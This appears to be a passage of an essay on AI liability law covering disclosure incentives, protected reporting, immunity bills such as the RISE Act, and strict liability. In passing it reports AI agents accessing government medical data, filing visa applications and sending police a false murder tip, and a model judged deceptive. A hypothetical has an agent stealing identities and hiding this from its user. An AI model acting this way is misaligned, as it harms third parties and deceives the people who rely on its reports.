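Ramakrishnan and his co-authors warn that a developer may avoid testing for dangers because the results could help a plaintiff. This is plausible, but they offer no data. The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers have told investigators not to write reports.

Evidence from AI companies is mixed on whether fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure. Jackson reports that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Anthropic informed two governments months after one of its agents tried to fill in American visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. But Kahn writes that Anthropic seems to have discovered these incidents only recently, while searching old logs, so poor monitoring explains the delay better than fear of a lawsuit. OpenAI also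 publicly admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive while dozens of families were suing it over other models.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in a 2010 study that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors did not cause a surge in lawsuits. An AI developer takes a larger risk, because admitting one flaw could invite claims from every hospital that uses the model.

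Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest several remedies. A legislature could require developers to investigate and record dangers, or treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care. It could also impose strict liability for some risks, so that a family wouldn't have to prove carelessness from the company's records. Even then, the company could gain by not keeping records that showed which system caused the harm.

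Protected reporting is a more modest solution, and American healthcare already has a version of it. Since 2005, federal law has let hospitals and doctors send reports of errors to approved safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still get the patient's medical records. Congress wrote the law for healthcare providers, so a similar law for AI would have to cover developers and their test results.

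Some legislators would go further and offer immunity. Haykel describes a 2025 California bill, SB 813, under which private organisations chartered by the state would audit developers. A developer that passed would gain a defence against injury claims. He shares Weil's worry that auditors who need developers' business would be lenient, and adds that an audit could be out of date within weeks. The scheme would also be voluntary, so the most careless developers could stay out.

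The federal RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors made when licensed professionals use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of how each system was trained, where it fails and what they have done about the risks. This would be a poor bargain for the triage tool. The hospital would learn more about the tool's weaknesses, but the developer, which could fix them most cheaply, would no longer pay damages for deaths those weaknesses caused, and the nurse and the hospital would bear the blame.

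Protected reporting takes away one source of evidence from a family, while immunity can end the family's case. Like the Ohio proposal, immunity also leaves a company little reason to exceed the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues find this especially worrying while safety research is at such an early stage.

### Who decides how much liability there is?

The Trump administration says it will not protect AI companies from liability. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused them of warning about human extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". Like Sacks, he said the companies could slow down whenever they liked. Amodei's essay, as Pringle describes it, asked for help with binding standards, which is not the same as immunity.

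But a regulator's approval can protect a company from lawsuits, as it did for the maker of the catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. Amodei has proposed a regulator that could test AI models and block their release, much as the FAA does for aircraft. A law creating one would have to say clearly whether families could still sue over a model the regulator had approved, as they generally can over an approved aircraft.

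According to Stanciuc, the liability framework Altman suggested deals with cyberattacks, so it would not help the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot. Altman said in October that the world should accept "some bad things" in return for AI's benefits, though not catastrophes. If the benefits are as large as he expects, his company should be able to compensate the people harmed. Weil would use grants or tax credits to reward a company for benefits it can't charge for, rather than let it leave the costs with its victims.

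Kahn says strict liability is gaining support, but warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer liable for harm caused by any triage tool built on its model might sell its own tool and shut out the start-ups. That could be safer, since one company would control the whole product, but hospitals would have fewer tools to choose from.

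Congress has considered limiting liability as well as extending it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The ban would probably have blocked liability rules written specifically for AI, but not ordinary negligence law, because that applies to everyone. The RISE Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

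Such a ban would threaten state laws like the one proposed in Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims may be unable to sue the user, who did nothing wrong, or to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Bessent's refusal to grant a shield would not help them, because current law may not make anyone liable. The bill would make the developer pay if a person would be liable for the same conduct and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.
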